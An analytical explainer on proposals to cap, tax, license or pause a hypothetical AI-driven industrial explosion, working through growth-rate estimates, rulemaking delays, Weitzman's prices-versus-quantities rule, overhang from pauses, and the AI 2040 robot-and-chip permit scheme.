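# Proposals to license, cap or throttle rapid automated industrial expansion

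## What would be slowed, and why oversight could fall behind

An industrial explosion is very fast growth of physical production once machines can build and run more machines without human labour. None has happened, but some researchers expect one if AI becomes able to do the work of engineers, managers and machine operators. Proposals to hold such growth to a pace that governments can supervise include caps on robot numbers, limits on electricity and computing power, licences for AI-run companies, human officers with authority over those companies, and switches that halt a plant. The urgency of these proposals depends on the speed of growth, which is usually measured by doubling time, the time it takes for a quantity such as the number of robots or total output to double.

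### Why labour holds growth back

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that the main limit on physical production is the supply of workers, which a country can't expand the way it can build factories. He notes that people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Investing much more would be pointless because nobody would be available to staff the extra factories.

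If robots could do the work, factories could produce labour as they do other goods. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, call such labour "accumulable" because an economy can add to its stock of workers by investing, as it does with machines. In their simplest model, technology stays constant and an AI system that replaces one worker costs about $15,000. Output then grows by more than 30% a year if the economy saves a fifth of its income, a savings rate that Western countries have reached before.

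Current growth is much slower than the expansion these proposals are meant to limit. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) counted 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025, 9% more than the year before. At that rate, the number doubles in about eight years.

### Three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar label a rough research note, sketches how such an explosion might unfold. AI would first direct human workers, who might wear cameras and microphones and receive constant advice, and it would replan whole factories around what it learned. Davidson and Hadshar put the gain at roughly tenfold: a factor of two from better workers, three from better-run firms, and two from office staff who move into manual jobs. Multiplying the three factors is generous, because well-run firms owe part of their lead to good workers. The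 gain also comes only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently a person can work.

Fully autonomous robot factories would follow. A network of factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so the network as a whole would reproduce, though no single robot would copy itself. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build larger structures. Small things replicate faster. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar argue that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks. That is an upper bound based on a biological analogy, without an engineering design to support it.

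They estimate a doubling time of about one year for the first robot factories, using two methods. The first compares what factories produce with what factories are worth. US manufacturing in 2022 added about $2.6 of value for every $5.4 of physical capital, so a sector that put all its output into expanding itself would double in roughly two years, and better management by AI might cut that by a factor of two to four. The second method starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. Working day and night at twice the average worker's productivity, it would do $240,000 of work a year and pay for itself in five months. Having to build new factories, instead of renting space in old ones, raises the estimate to between one and two years, but removing the cost of human engineers and managers lowers it to about one. The note is not quite consistent, since its appendix concludes that early doublings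 would take "a few years, rather than months or decades".

### Binder's calculation

Binder reaches a similar number with far more data. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Davidson and Hadshar credit him and a colleague with suggesting the factory comparison.

He uses input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. Every five years the US Census Bureau asks businesses what they buy and from whom, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns the answers into tables. The latest detailed tables cover 402 industries in 2017. They show, for example, how much electricity, ore and machining go into each dollar of smelted aluminium. Companion tables show the equipment and buildings each industry holds.

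Binder then replaces every industry's workers with robots and computing power, whose cost barely affects the result, and works out how fast the whole system could expand if it reinvested everything. With a single product this would be easy. A stock of machines worth $100 that turns out $60 of new machines a year, over and above materials and wear, grows by 60% a year. With hundreds of products the industries have to grow in step, because spare steel is useless without the concrete and motors that go with it. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026), the technical version, treats this as a matrix problem, which in one common notation reads:

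(I − A − D)x = gKx

Here x is the list of every industry's output, A the materials each industry uses up per dollar of output, D the replacement of worn-out capital, K the capital each industry needs, I the identity matrix and g the growth rate. Only one value of g lets every industry have a positive output. This value, called the von Neumann growth rate, is the fastest pace that the production methods in the tables can sustain.

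Binder allows for costlier mining, a one-month delay for equipment and a six-month delay for buildings. He then gets a growth rate of 0.59 a year (doubling in 1.2 years) if plants run at emergency levels of use, and 0.95 a year (doubling in nine months) if they never stop. His headline figure is therefore roughly one doubling a year. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. Tables for other rich countries give comparable results. All these figures describe physical output, not GDP, because the prices used to calculate GDP would collapse.

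The first doubling would take much longer because today's economy produces too many services and consumer goods and too few machine tools. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* (Binder, 2026) models the changeover with a coarser table of 71 sectors and keeps consumption from falling below its present level. In the model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months, from a low base. Output of electricity and other utilities, which Binder considers the best single proxy for the size of the economy, takes about four years to double and about two more to double again. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches the hundreds of millions by the eighth. A government that tracked only total output would see an ordinary boom while the robot industry multiplied.

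### The premise and the doubts

All of this depends on AI that can do all the cognitive work humans do, at a competitive cost. Binder calls this artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to it. He argues that AGI could do physical work too, because a system able to do every remote job could also control a robot. His estimate assumes no new science, no self-improving AI and the production methods of 2017, so it is cautious if one accepts the premise.

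Many economists do not accept that AI would cause rapid industrial expansion. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models production as a chain of tasks that cannot easily substitute for one another, so the slowest tasks, or "weak links", limit total output. If machines perform a share *s* of the economy with infinite productivity, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ measures how easily one task substitutes for another. The paper sets σ at 0.3 and takes cognitive labour to be a third of GDP, so infinitely productive AI in all cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth.

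That result assumes people still do the physical work, whereas Binder assumes robots do it, so the two calculations answer different questions. Jones and Tonetti also consider full automation. If no essential task stays with people and machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and explodes before 2060. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If 5% of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve at those tasks. Their draft is preliminary, and they measured past automation by querying ChatGPT. When they halve the automation rate it gave them, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

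History so far favours the sceptics. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary of an article by Charles Jones, notes that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even with the arrival of electrification, antibiotics and the computer. Binder replies that all of this happened in economies that could not manufacture workers. He also thinks that a few leftover tasks would limit growth only late, since workers freed from everything else could do them. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, he describes the forecast of slow growth as "implicitly a prediction that full automation will not happen", and adds that it may be right. This does seem to be the central disagreement. The one-year figure applies to an economy that is already fully automated, so it does not show whether or when there will be one. Erdil and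 Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at "about even".

Slow adoption is a weaker objection to the growth but matters more for oversight. Binder considers a few years of delay negligible next to the uncertainty over when AGI will arrive, but those years could give a legislature time to pass a law. However, Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the gains but may speed up the risks, because damage to one link can seriously harm the whole chain.

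Binder has a good deal of evidence on resources. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even steep rises in its cost would slow growth little. Oil is the exception, because building the capital for an economy four times larger would largely exhaust the reserves. An economy that ran instead on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would double in closer to two years than one. The question of chips is less settled. Readers who commented on his technical version objected that advanced chip-making, a very complex industry with long lead times, might not scale up at any price. Binder was sceptical but conceded that he had not investigated this in detail and that one of his larger sectors could contain a hidden bottleneck.

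### Rule-making against doubling times

Suppose an industry doubles every year and a regulator needs two years to write a rule for it. If there are 1,000 robot factories when drafting begins, there will be 4,000 when the rule takes effect, and the same number of inspectors can give each factory only a quarter of the planned attention. More generally, the industry grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*), where *T* is the time the rule takes and *d* is the doubling time.

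Two years is a middling estimate of how long a US federal rule takes. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found an average of about four years across 16 rules, with a range from about one year to nearly 14, though the sample was not representative. *Public Citizen*, an article in the magazine Safety+Health, reports that the campaign group of that name found an average of 2.4 years for economically significant rules. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median of 401 days and attributes the reputation for slowness to a few outliers. However, it counts only from when an agency publishes a proposal, so it leaves out the time spent drafting.

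The table applies the formula to these durations. Each entry is the industry's size when the rule is ready, divided by its size when work on the rule began.

| Time to make the rule | Growth of 9% a year (industrial robots in 2025) | Doubling every 20 months | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 401 days | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 2 years | 1.2 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 4 years | 1.4 | 5.3 | 16 |

Rules can be slow to take effect even after they are written. The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its requirements for high-risk AI systems were due to apply two years later. Less than a week before that date, on 27 July 2026, an amending regulation took effect, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The trade body Leaseurope's *New Application Dates High Risk AI System Rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December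 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside products. An industry that doubled every year would grow about tenfold between the Act's entry into force and the earlier of those dates.

Government delay can also slow the growth itself, but only where a plant needs permission before it starts. An agency that writes rules for plants already running has to keep up with growth it does not slow. In a simple model from Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* (2026), if capital would grow at a rate *r* without delay, and each new piece waits a time *T* before it produces anything, the actual rate *g* satisfies *g* = *r*e^(−*gT*). If an economy would otherwise double in about ten months, a two-year wait for all new capital stretches its doubling time to about 22 months. Binder estimates that production methods redesigned for cheap labour could bring doubling times down to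 between four and eight months, but he assumes that AGI removes regulatory time altogether.

### The instruments

The proposals restrict different things. They cannot yet be tested on a fully automated economy, because no country has one. Binder expects that some country would always permit the robots, so each proposal must also deal with leakage, which occurs when a restricted activity moves to a place or takes a form that the rule does not cover.

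Several proposals would regulate quantities. A cap is a legal upper limit on a quantity or its rate of growth, and could fix how many robots or chips enter service each year. Under cap-and-trade, firms could buy and sell permits from a fixed total. Limits on electricity and data-centre construction would ration inputs that an automated industry needs to expand. Limits on compute, or computing power, would restrict the AI that directs the machines. A quantity rule can also be a throttle, such as a tax, a queue or a required review, which slows growth without forbidding it.

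An autonomous firm is a company in which AI makes the day-to-day decisions. Under licensing, such a firm would need permission to operate, which an authority could refuse, attach conditions to, suspend or revoke. Other rules would require the firm to keep human officers with the knowledge and legal power to overrule its systems. Stop controls, often called kill switches, are devices or legal powers that halt a robot, a plant or an entire firm.

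## When a slower pace helps, and whether to use caps or taxes

Slowing an industry deprives people of goods its factories would have made. The most developed economic argument for doing so anyway is that it gives society time to learn. If nobody knows whether a technology will prove disastrous, and abandoning it later would be hard, a society may do better to adopt it gradually and watch what happens.

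### Learning before committing

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy of many sectors, each using either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, in which case every sector using it suffers continuing damage and some cannot switch back. The paper's example is schools that come to rely on language models and can't give them up even if students learn less. A country that had closed its human-run plants and lost its skilled workers might also be unable to go back.

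Nobody in the model knows at the outset whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it strikes at random at an average rate λ, so every quiet year is mild evidence that the technology is safe. The believed probability of disaster, µ, falls according to

dµ/dt = −λµ(1 − µ)

In the worked example, µ, the probability that a disaster will eventually happen, starts at 20%. If a disaster is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Under the formula, µ falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40.

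A planner who wants the most output over time, net of damage, switches a sector to the new technology when

N − O > µλη [O/(ρ − g) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − h)]

N and O are the sector's outputs with the new and old technologies, and h and g are the growth rates of those outputs. The planner discounts the future at the rate ρ, η is the chance that the sector gets stuck, and δ is the damage as a multiple of output. The left side is the extra output available today, and the right side is the expected loss from getting stuck. As µ falls, the right side shrinks, and the sectors that would do the least damage switch first. The planner is cautious only because the switch may be irreversible. If η were zero, the planner would switch as soon as the new technology produced more than the old one.

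With a discount rate of 4%, an old technology growing at 2% a year, damage of one to five times output and an even chance of getting stuck, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new technology grows at 2.6%. When it grows at 3.8%, adoption takes almost 60. Faster growth therefore calls for slower adoption, for two reasons. The damage grows along with the technology. And when growth is nearly as fast as the discount rate, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a few years' delay loses little of it while a disaster could ruin all of it. (In the early years faster growth can have the opposite effect, because the new technology pulls ahead sooner.)

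The result depends heavily on the assumption that damage rises in proportion to what the technology can do. When Acemoglu and Lensman hold damage constant, faster growth makes faster adoption optimal. They argue that proportional damage suits AI, since a more capable system does more harm in the wrong hands. The assumption is less obviously right for factories, because growth in their model comes from better technology, whereas Binder's industrial explosion comes from more machines of the same design. Building a thousandth robot plant doesn't make an accident at the first any worse, unless all thousand run on the same software and can fail together.

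The model also assumes that growth stays below the discount rate. An economy that doubles every year grows at a continuous rate of 69%, far above any discount rate in ordinary use, and at that rate the model's sums become infinite. The model therefore gives a reason for caution about an industrial explosion, but it can't be used to set a timetable for one.

The paper also assumes that knowledge arrives with time, regardless of how much anyone uses the technology. That is doubtful for factories, because a country with no robot plants learns little about how they fail. The paper acknowledges that early adoption might speed up learning and could justify experiments in a few sectors. The assumption seems to me wrong for industrial policy, and dropping it favours a small, closely monitored start over a ban.

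### What waiting costs

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, measures the harm of delay in lives lost. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that he expects superintelligent AI to cure. He considers only people alive now, who in his simplest case have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Launching it immediately would then lengthen their expected lives if the probability *x* that it kills everyone is below about 97%, since (1 − *x*) × 1,400 must exceed 40.

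When he assumes that safety improves with time, waiting is often worthwhile, though usually for less than ten years. The best wait is longest when safety improves fairly slowly. If it improves fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves at all, waiting achieves little. In many cases he prefers to move quickly until the technology is ready, then pause briefly before full use, because researchers learn most when they can study the real system.

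These figures assume a lifespan that nobody has achieved, and they leave out future generations, whose existence would also be at stake. They are about AI development and apply only weakly to factories. The gains come from medical discoveries, so a government that capped robot factories but left medical research alone would lose few of those gains.

A factory cap would mostly delay material comfort. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If output doubles every 20 months, his figure for an economy that reinvests half of what it makes, tenfold growth takes about five and a half years. If a cap stretched the doubling time to four years, the same growth would take more than 13 years. That delay would be a serious loss for people who are poor now, so a cap would be justified only if it prevented something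 worse.

### Weitzman's rule

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, unregulated firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors if the most harmful uses are the most profitable. A separate tax for each sector, equal to the expected damage that firms there would not bear, corrects both problems. A uniform tax cannot reverse the order, so Acemoglu and Lensman suggest combining it with a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors. The ideal tax falls toward zero over time only if society learns about the danger faster than the technology improves.

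Instead of taxing robots, a government could cap their number directly. With perfect knowledge the choice would not matter, because for any cap there is a tax that leads firms to build the same number. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) examines which works better when the regulator is unsure of the costs. One of its examples is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply the planes is wasteful, since some could do it more cheaply than others. But offering a price per flight could bring too few planes, with disastrous results, or far more than needed.

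To apply his analysis here, treat restraint as the thing society is buying. Let *q* be the number of robots that firms refrain from building, *B*(*q*) the harm avoided and *C*(*q*) the output lost. The advantage of a tax over a cap is then approximately

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

Here σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about the cost of restraint. C″ is the slope of the marginal cost, or how quickly the cost of forgoing one more robot rises as more are forgone. B″ is the slope of the marginal benefit, which is negative because forgoing the first robots prevents the most harm. A tax is better when Δ is positive, and a cap is better when it is negative.

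Under a tax, firms build more robots when robots turn out to be more valuable than the regulator thought. The formula includes this as a gain of σ²/(2C″), and subtracts a loss of σ²|B″|/(2C″²) because the number of robots moves away from the target. If the marginal benefit is steeper than the marginal cost, the loss is larger and the cap is better. If uncertainty about the harm is unrelated to uncertainty about the cost, it affects both instruments equally and drops out of the formula.

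Suppose a country has 100 inspectors and each can supervise ten automated plants. A 1,001st plant would run unsupervised, so harm may rise sharply at that point, and a cap of 1,000 makes sense. Job losses or pollution grow more evenly with each plant, so a tax makes more sense for them because it lets the most valuable plants go ahead. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (Calero, 2026) makes the same distinction for AI development, matching caps to loss of control and catastrophic misuse, and taxes to unemployment and other harms that build up gradually. This part of the argument applies to factories with little change, since it depends on how the harm grows and not on what causes it.

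How fast the regulator can correct a mistake also matters. Weitzman points out that the choice between caps and taxes would not matter if planners could adjust either one continually and producers responded at once. Regulators could not keep up this way with an industry that doubles every year, because it would outgrow a wrong tax rate before an agency could revise it.

The rule also applies when several countries regulate the same problem. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, finds that each jurisdiction does best to compare the slopes of its own benefits and costs, as long as the uncertainties in different places are independent. They might not be independent if countries ran their factories on the same AI models. A country that considered only its own slopes could also choose a tax when its neighbours, who share the danger, would want a cap.

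### Taxing robots and chips

Binder finds that making robots and chips, the obvious things to tax, ten times as expensive would barely change the growth rate of a fully automated economy, because they are a small part of what it produces. Most of its investment goes into buildings, power plants and other machinery.

A tax on robots and chips slows growth less when they make up a smaller share of the cost of new industrial capacity. Suppose their share is 1%. A tax that raised their price tenfold would raise the total cost by 9% and lengthen a doubling time of one year to about 13 months. To lengthen it to two years, the tax would have to raise their price about a hundredfold. If their share were 5%, a tenfold rise would lengthen the doubling time to about 17 months.

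A tax may have more effect at the start, while firms can still hire people instead. In one of Binder's examples, a $30,000 robot working around the clock replaces labour that costs $30 an hour and pays for itself in six weeks. If a tax raised the price tenfold, the robot would take about 14 months to pay for itself. That might put off a cautious buyer, but the robot would still be a good investment. If it lasted five years, it would do about $1.3 million of work at that wage, so the tax would have to raise its price more than 40-fold before human workers became cheaper, ignoring electricity and repairs.

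Tax revenue also stays in the economy, unlike a real increase in costs. If the government invested the money in more factories, growth would hardly slow. If it spent the money on pensions, schools or a cash payment to every citizen, less would be left for expansion. Higher consumption would therefore slow growth much more than higher robot prices. Binder's doubling time is 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. If growth is proportional to the share reinvested, a doubling time of four years would require people to consume about four-fifths of output, which is roughly what they consume today.

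These numbers make a tax on robots a promising source of revenue but a poor way to control growth. They also strengthen the case for caps under Weitzman's rule, but only if each extra robot does more harm than the last. If every robot did the same harm, B″ would be zero and the formula would favour a tax. Binder assumes that each industry uses its inputs in fixed proportions, so an extra robot is worth about as much as the one before it, and the marginal cost of restraint is nearly flat. When C″ is close to zero, even a gentle rise in the harm done by each extra robot makes the formula favour a cap. A tax somewhat below the value of a robot changes little, a tax above it stops construction, and the regulator does not know that value in advance. Real firms would soften this effect by finding substitutes, but a cap would still directly limit the supply of a cheap but indispensable input, whereas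 a tax would only raise its price.

### Why a short early pause may gain little

A government might instead stop growth for a few months and use the time to prepare. Calero, who writes about AI development, argues that the value of a pause depends on its timing. Preparation does the most good in a "critical window", the range of AI capabilities close enough to the danger for people to study it but still short of it. In this window, safety researchers can test systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and politicians can see the first job losses. A pause long before the window delays AI's entry into it but does not give people more time to prepare once AI is there.

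A pause may even leave society less time in the critical window because of overhang, the growth potential that builds up under a limit and is released quickly when the limit is lifted. During a six-month halt to large training runs, chips keep getting better and researchers keep finding more efficient methods, so companies can train much stronger models for the same money when the halt ends. The pause shortens society's time if this burst of progress falls within the window. Calero therefore prefers a slowdown that begins before the window and lasts all the way through it, such as a cap on research computing. People also have to use the extra time to prepare. Spending longer near dangerous capabilities gives thieves more time to steal a model, so a slowdown that nobody uses can make matters worse.

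AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on training leads to rapid progress later only if somebody suddenly lifts or evades the limit and progress can then catch up with where it would have been. Calero accepts that catching up becomes harder after a long slowdown, because chipmakers who expect weaker demand invest less. A complete pause could still be right if danger appears abruptly, if no warning signs precede it, or if no slower pace would leave enough time for the necessary preparation.

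In November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejected a general pause but called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026). He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym 2026), the main purpose was to improve alignment and protection against theft of the model. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

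The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the six-week delay into its model of AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. The estimate does not measure whether the delay was worthwhile, since better security may be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive only slightly later.

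A wait that applies to every new model has a larger effect. Amodei proposes that companies hold back each significantly stronger model from AI research for 60 to 90 days. In the AI Futures Project's model, this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found a similar delay for superintelligence, but they used the same group's model, so their result isn't independent confirmation. Lasting limits have an even larger effect. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that holding research on new capabilities to 15% of companies' computing power from January 2027 would delay the explosive phase of AI progress by a year.

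A country cannot make up for factories it did not build during a pause, whereas software can improve during a halt to training. If the country has 1,000 robot plants when a one-year pause begins, it still has 1,000 when the pause ends and has to grow from there, so all its later growth is delayed by a year.

Overhang can still arise in two ways. If the rule covers only robots in service, firms can build sheds and power lines and stockpile parts, then switch everything on when the rule ends. Engineers can also improve their designs during the pause. If the number of plants doubles every year, 1,000 plants become 8,000 in three years. If better designs cut the doubling time to eight months, the same growth takes two years, and inspectors lose a year in the period when they need it. The true loss would probably be smaller, because some of that improvement would have happened without a pause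 and some depends on practice that a pause prevents.

A waiting period for each new plant avoids part of this problem because it slows every round of growth, as the construction delays in Binder's formula do. A single pause doesn't change the doubling time once growth resumes.

### Fixed, scheduled and triggered limits

A lasting limit can take several forms. A fixed limit sets one number, such as 10 million robots. A scheduled limit rises along a path that the law sets in advance. A triggered limit does not restrict growth until some measurement crosses a threshold, then tightens automatically.

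The table compares the three in an invented case. A country starts with 10 million robots and could double that number every year. The scheduled limit rises by 25% a year. The triggered limit is set to start when the country reaches 40 million robots, but the regulator receives the count six months late. After that, it also allows growth of 25% a year.

| Limit | Robots after four years | How many times more the country could have had |
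|---|---|---|
| None | 160 million | – |
| Fixed | 10 million | 16 |
| Scheduled | 24 million | 6.6 |
| Triggered | 79 million | 2 |

The last column is a rough measure of how tempting it would be to cheat. Calero argues that breaking a rule on AI becomes cheaper and more rewarding as the gap between what is allowed and what is possible widens. The argument applies equally to factories. A fixed limit is the simplest to write and to check, but the temptation to break it grows every year. A limit that rises on a schedule removes some of that temptation and lets firms plan ahead, but the legislature has to guess years in advance how fast supervision will improve.

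Bostrom's work supports making limits depend on evidence. In one version of his model, decision-makers do not know how dangerous a new system is, and they run further tests as safety work progresses. These crude tests can identify a terrible system but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk of catastrophe from a 20% one. Decision-makers still do better by launching early after repeated passes and waiting after failures than by fixing a launch date. Bostrom adds that this works only if they are willing to let the results change their decision.

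Calero suggests tightening restrictions automatically, either through "circuit-breakers" that operate without a new decision or through a planned path of restrictions that continues unless someone overrides it. Either would spare the regulator of a fast-growing industry the years that rule-making takes, but the delay in measurement would remain. In the table, a limit triggered at 40 million robots doesn't begin to work until the number has passed 56 million, an overshoot of 41%. To stop at 40 million, a regulator would have to set the trigger at about 28 million.

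In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) expect that a cap on the share of computing power used for AI research would slow progress immediately, while rules keeping the newest or most capable models out of that research would matter more in the long run. They would ideally use both. Because a trigger can come too late, an industrial version might combine a generous schedule from the first year with a trigger that tightens it.

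Choosing what should trigger a limit is harder than choosing its level. Weitzman describes the ideal instruction to a producer as a full schedule of what to do in every circumstance, but rejects it as impractical. Such a schedule is expensive to write and hard to understand, and often only the producer knows which circumstance has arisen. A trigger based on self-reported accidents would also depend on what the producer knows, so a firm could delay the limit by not reporting them. Robots in service, electricity use and plants per inspector are cruder signs of danger, but outsiders can measure them.

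## Tradable permits for robots and chips

The most detailed proposal so far for capping growth appears in *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026. It is a year-by-year account of how the United States and China might delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* calls this course, Plan A, "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", although it is meant to forecast what would happen if governments followed the plan. No government has adopted it. Most of the plan concerns AI research, and the permits for robots and chips are a small part of it.

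### How the scheme works

In the story, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 that restricts advanced AI research to data centres both sides can inspect. During the 2030s, AI speeds up the economy so much that growth becomes dangerous. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains why in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. If the two economies started at the same size and America's grew by 150% a year while China's grew by 100%, America's would be about nine times the size of China's after ten years, and the United States could easily crush its rival. Somebody might also use the technology behind a cancer cure to make biological weapons.

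The countries in the deal therefore confine AI-enabled industry to special economic zones, which they all monitor in much the same way as the data centres. They also agree to let total production of robots and computing power grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the United States has a cap of 80 million robots, roughly one for every four Americans. Its chip cap is equivalent to 5 billion of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, which were introduced in 2022.

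Firms would need a permit for each robot, and strong demand would push the price of a permit to about $200,000. In an ordinary auction, each firm would state how many permits it wanted and at what price, and the government would accept the highest bids until the permits ran out. Firms could trade permits afterwards. Suppose a robot earns $250,000 a year for a battery maker and $100,000 for a furniture maker. Both gain if the furniture maker sells its permit to the battery maker, and the number of robots stays the same. The government would only have to set the total, without judging which factories should get robots.

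The government pays most of the permit fees to all American adults as a "Citizen's Dividend", which starts at $45,000 per person in 2032, according to Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab*. These figures are roughly consistent. Selling 80 million robot permits at $200,000 each would raise $16 trillion, about half of what the US economy now produces in a year. Paying $45,000 to about 270 million adults would cost $12 trillion, three-quarters of the robot permit revenue. Chip permits would add revenue, but firms that bought lasting permits in 2031 would not pay again in 2032.

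Accounts of the later payments differ. Webull's headline figure is $1 million per person by 2035. In Alexander's account, the dividend starts at $25,000 in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. The description of *Buying Into the Singularity*, a podcast interview with two of the authors, mentions $1 million a year rising to $10 million by 2040. Alexander's amounts allow for extreme deflation, so they depend heavily on the choice of prices. None of these figures is very useful for budgeting.

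The dividend would give every adult an interest in permit income, which is different from an interest in safety. If the government doubled the number of permits and the price fell by less than half, dividend payments would rise, so voters might press for a looser cap. Firms that already held permits would want the opposite, because new permits would make theirs less valuable.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose tradable permits for AI computing, but their aim is to reward efficiency. They argue that the industry's reliance on ever larger models has pushed out academics and smaller companies and increased environmental harm. An auction like the one above would do little for a university, which would have to bid against companies that already outspend it.

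### What may grow fourfold

Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, describe a tighter limit of "one doubling per year via compute cap-and-trade". In the scenario itself, the countries cap "total robot and compute production" at "4x annual growth", or two doublings a year. The single doubling seems to describe the whole economy. Rodriguez and Cox also report GDP growth of about 85% by 2032–33, a rate that doubles an economy in 13 or 14 months. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, another introduction to the interview, also uses the yearly doubling to describe economic growth.

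The figure of 80 million could mean either the number of robots in service in 2032 or the number that factories may build that year. In the second case, if production had quadrupled every year until then, the total built by the end of 2032 would be about 107 million.

A limit of fourfold growth a year is generous, since Binder's fully automated economy doubles only about once a year without a cap. It could still restrict robots for a few years, because they start from a very small number and can multiply much faster than total output. China aims to have the capacity to deploy tens of thousands of humanoid robots by the end of 2026, according to the Wilson Center's *The Deployment Gap*. A fleet of 50,000 at that point would reach 80 million in the spring of 2032 if it quadrupled every year.

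After that, the cap would soon stop limiting the number of robots. Four more years of quadrupling would raise it 256-fold, to 20 billion robots in the United States alone, more than two for every person on Earth. An economy growing by 85% a year would grow only 12-fold in that time. Well before then, firms would probably want fewer robots than the law allowed, and permits would become nearly worthless.

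The limit is also loose compared with how fast governments work. If a regulator took two years to write a rule, the number of robots could grow 16-fold in that time without exceeding the limit. If one inspector could supervise 1,000 robots, the country would need 80,000 inspectors in 2032 and 320,000 a year later. Governments would have to rely on AI for most inspections, so their supervision would be only as trustworthy as those AI systems.

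The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* does not aim for slow growth. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, adding that people have to avoid the risks if they want to benefit from the abundance. A reader commenting on the launch post quotes a footnote in which world GDP grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70% a year, even with the limits on robots.

### What a permit is worth

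At a wage of $30 an hour, Binder's $30,000 robot saves its owner $720 a day and pays for itself in about six weeks. A $200,000 permit would raise the total cost to $230,000 and the payback time to ten and a half months, ignoring electricity and repairs.

That is still an excellent investment for a machine that does about $1.3 million of work in five years, so the permit looks cheap. Competing firms should bid up the price of permits until an additional robot earns no more than any other investment.

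A price of $200,000 makes sense if buyers want their money back within a year, since they would then pay at most about $233,000. Wanting it back that soon would be very impatient today, but in an economy growing by 85% a year, money invested elsewhere might nearly double in a year, and buyers would also expect next year's robots to make robot labour cheaper.

Robot labour may also be cheap already. A robot that never stops works about as many hours as four full-time employees, so 80 million robots would match the hours of more than 330 million workers, roughly twice the present American workforce. Pay for work that robots can do would probably fall below $30 an hour. The table shows how lower pay would change the calculation. Its last two columns give the highest permit price at which a buyer would recover the full cost within one year or five, ignoring interest.

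| Hourly wage | Payback without a permit | Payback with a $200,000 permit | Highest permit price, one year | Highest permit price, five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 6 weeks | 10.5 months | $233,000 | $1.28 million |
| $15 | 12 weeks | 21 months | $101,000 | $627,000 |
| $10 | 4 months | 2.6 years | $58,000 | $408,000 |
| $5 | 8 months | 5.3 years | $14,000 | $189,000 |

When the wage falls by half, the amount a one-year buyer would pay for the permit falls by more than half, because the robot costs as much as before. Cheaper robots have a much smaller effect. Forethought cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs have recently fallen by 40% a year. At that rate, the $30,000 robot would cost $18,000 a year later, and a buyer would pay only $12,000 more for the permit.

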